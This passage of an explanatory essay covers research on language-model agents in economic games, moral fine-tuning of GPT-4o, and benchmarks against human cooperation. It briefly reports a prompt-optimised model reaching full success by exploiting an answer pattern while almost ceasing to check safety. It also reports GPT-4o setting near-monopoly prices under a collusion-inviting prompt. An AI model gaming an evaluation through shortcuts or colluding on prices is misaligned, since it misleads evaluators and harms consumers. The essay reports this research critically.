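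Malenfant also used an automatic method to improve the models' prompts. Muse Spark's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the model almost stopped checking. The most attractive option in the examples was always the unsafe one, and the new prompts relied on that pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it. The robot on the bridge similarly fails because it relies on a pattern that no longer holds.

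Another approach is to train a model to have particular moral preferences. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o for this purpose in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They computed the best choices in economic games for a selfish agent and for a "Kantian" one, then trained a separate version of the model on each set. In the standard formula of the economists Alger and Weibull, a Kantian agent that chooses x when its partner chooses y maximises

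(1 − κ) · u(x, y) + κ · u(x, x)

where u is its own payoff and κ is the weight on what would happen if both chose x.

The training also affected choices outside the games. Both versions approved of self-driving cars that save the most lives, but only the selfish one became less willing to buy such a car when its family would be at risk. In a simulated market with two sellers, the Kantian version set the lowest prices, even when the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion. The original GPT-4o set the highest prices under that prompt, close to monopoly prices.

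The formula does not protect an agent from exploitation. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, an agent with κ above 0.5 cooperates even if it knows that its partner will defect, because cooperating is then worth 2κ to it and defecting is worth 1. A partner who learns this can defect every time.

These experiments show more about how models choose than about whether they can plan for the effects of their own ethics. The partners in the study by de Melo and colleagues followed a fixed rule for reacting to the previous round. GPT-5.2's defection in the last round suggests that it had cooperated earlier partly to benefit in later rounds, which is a simple form of foresight. Succeeding on the bridge is harder because the robot must predict how people will change their habits over many encounters.

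Simulating those people with language models could mislead designers. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares twelve models with results from human experiments. People cooperate in about 20% to 50% of prisoner's dilemma choices, while every model was either far more cooperative than that or entirely uncooperative. Only three models reproduced the decline in human cooperation over repeated rounds. In the public goods game, only one model reproduced the usual decline in contributions, although a simple formula for people who cooperate if others do matched that decline well. For now, a hospital that wants to know whether visitors will learn to push in front of its robot would do better to observe them, and to keep observing as they get used to it.
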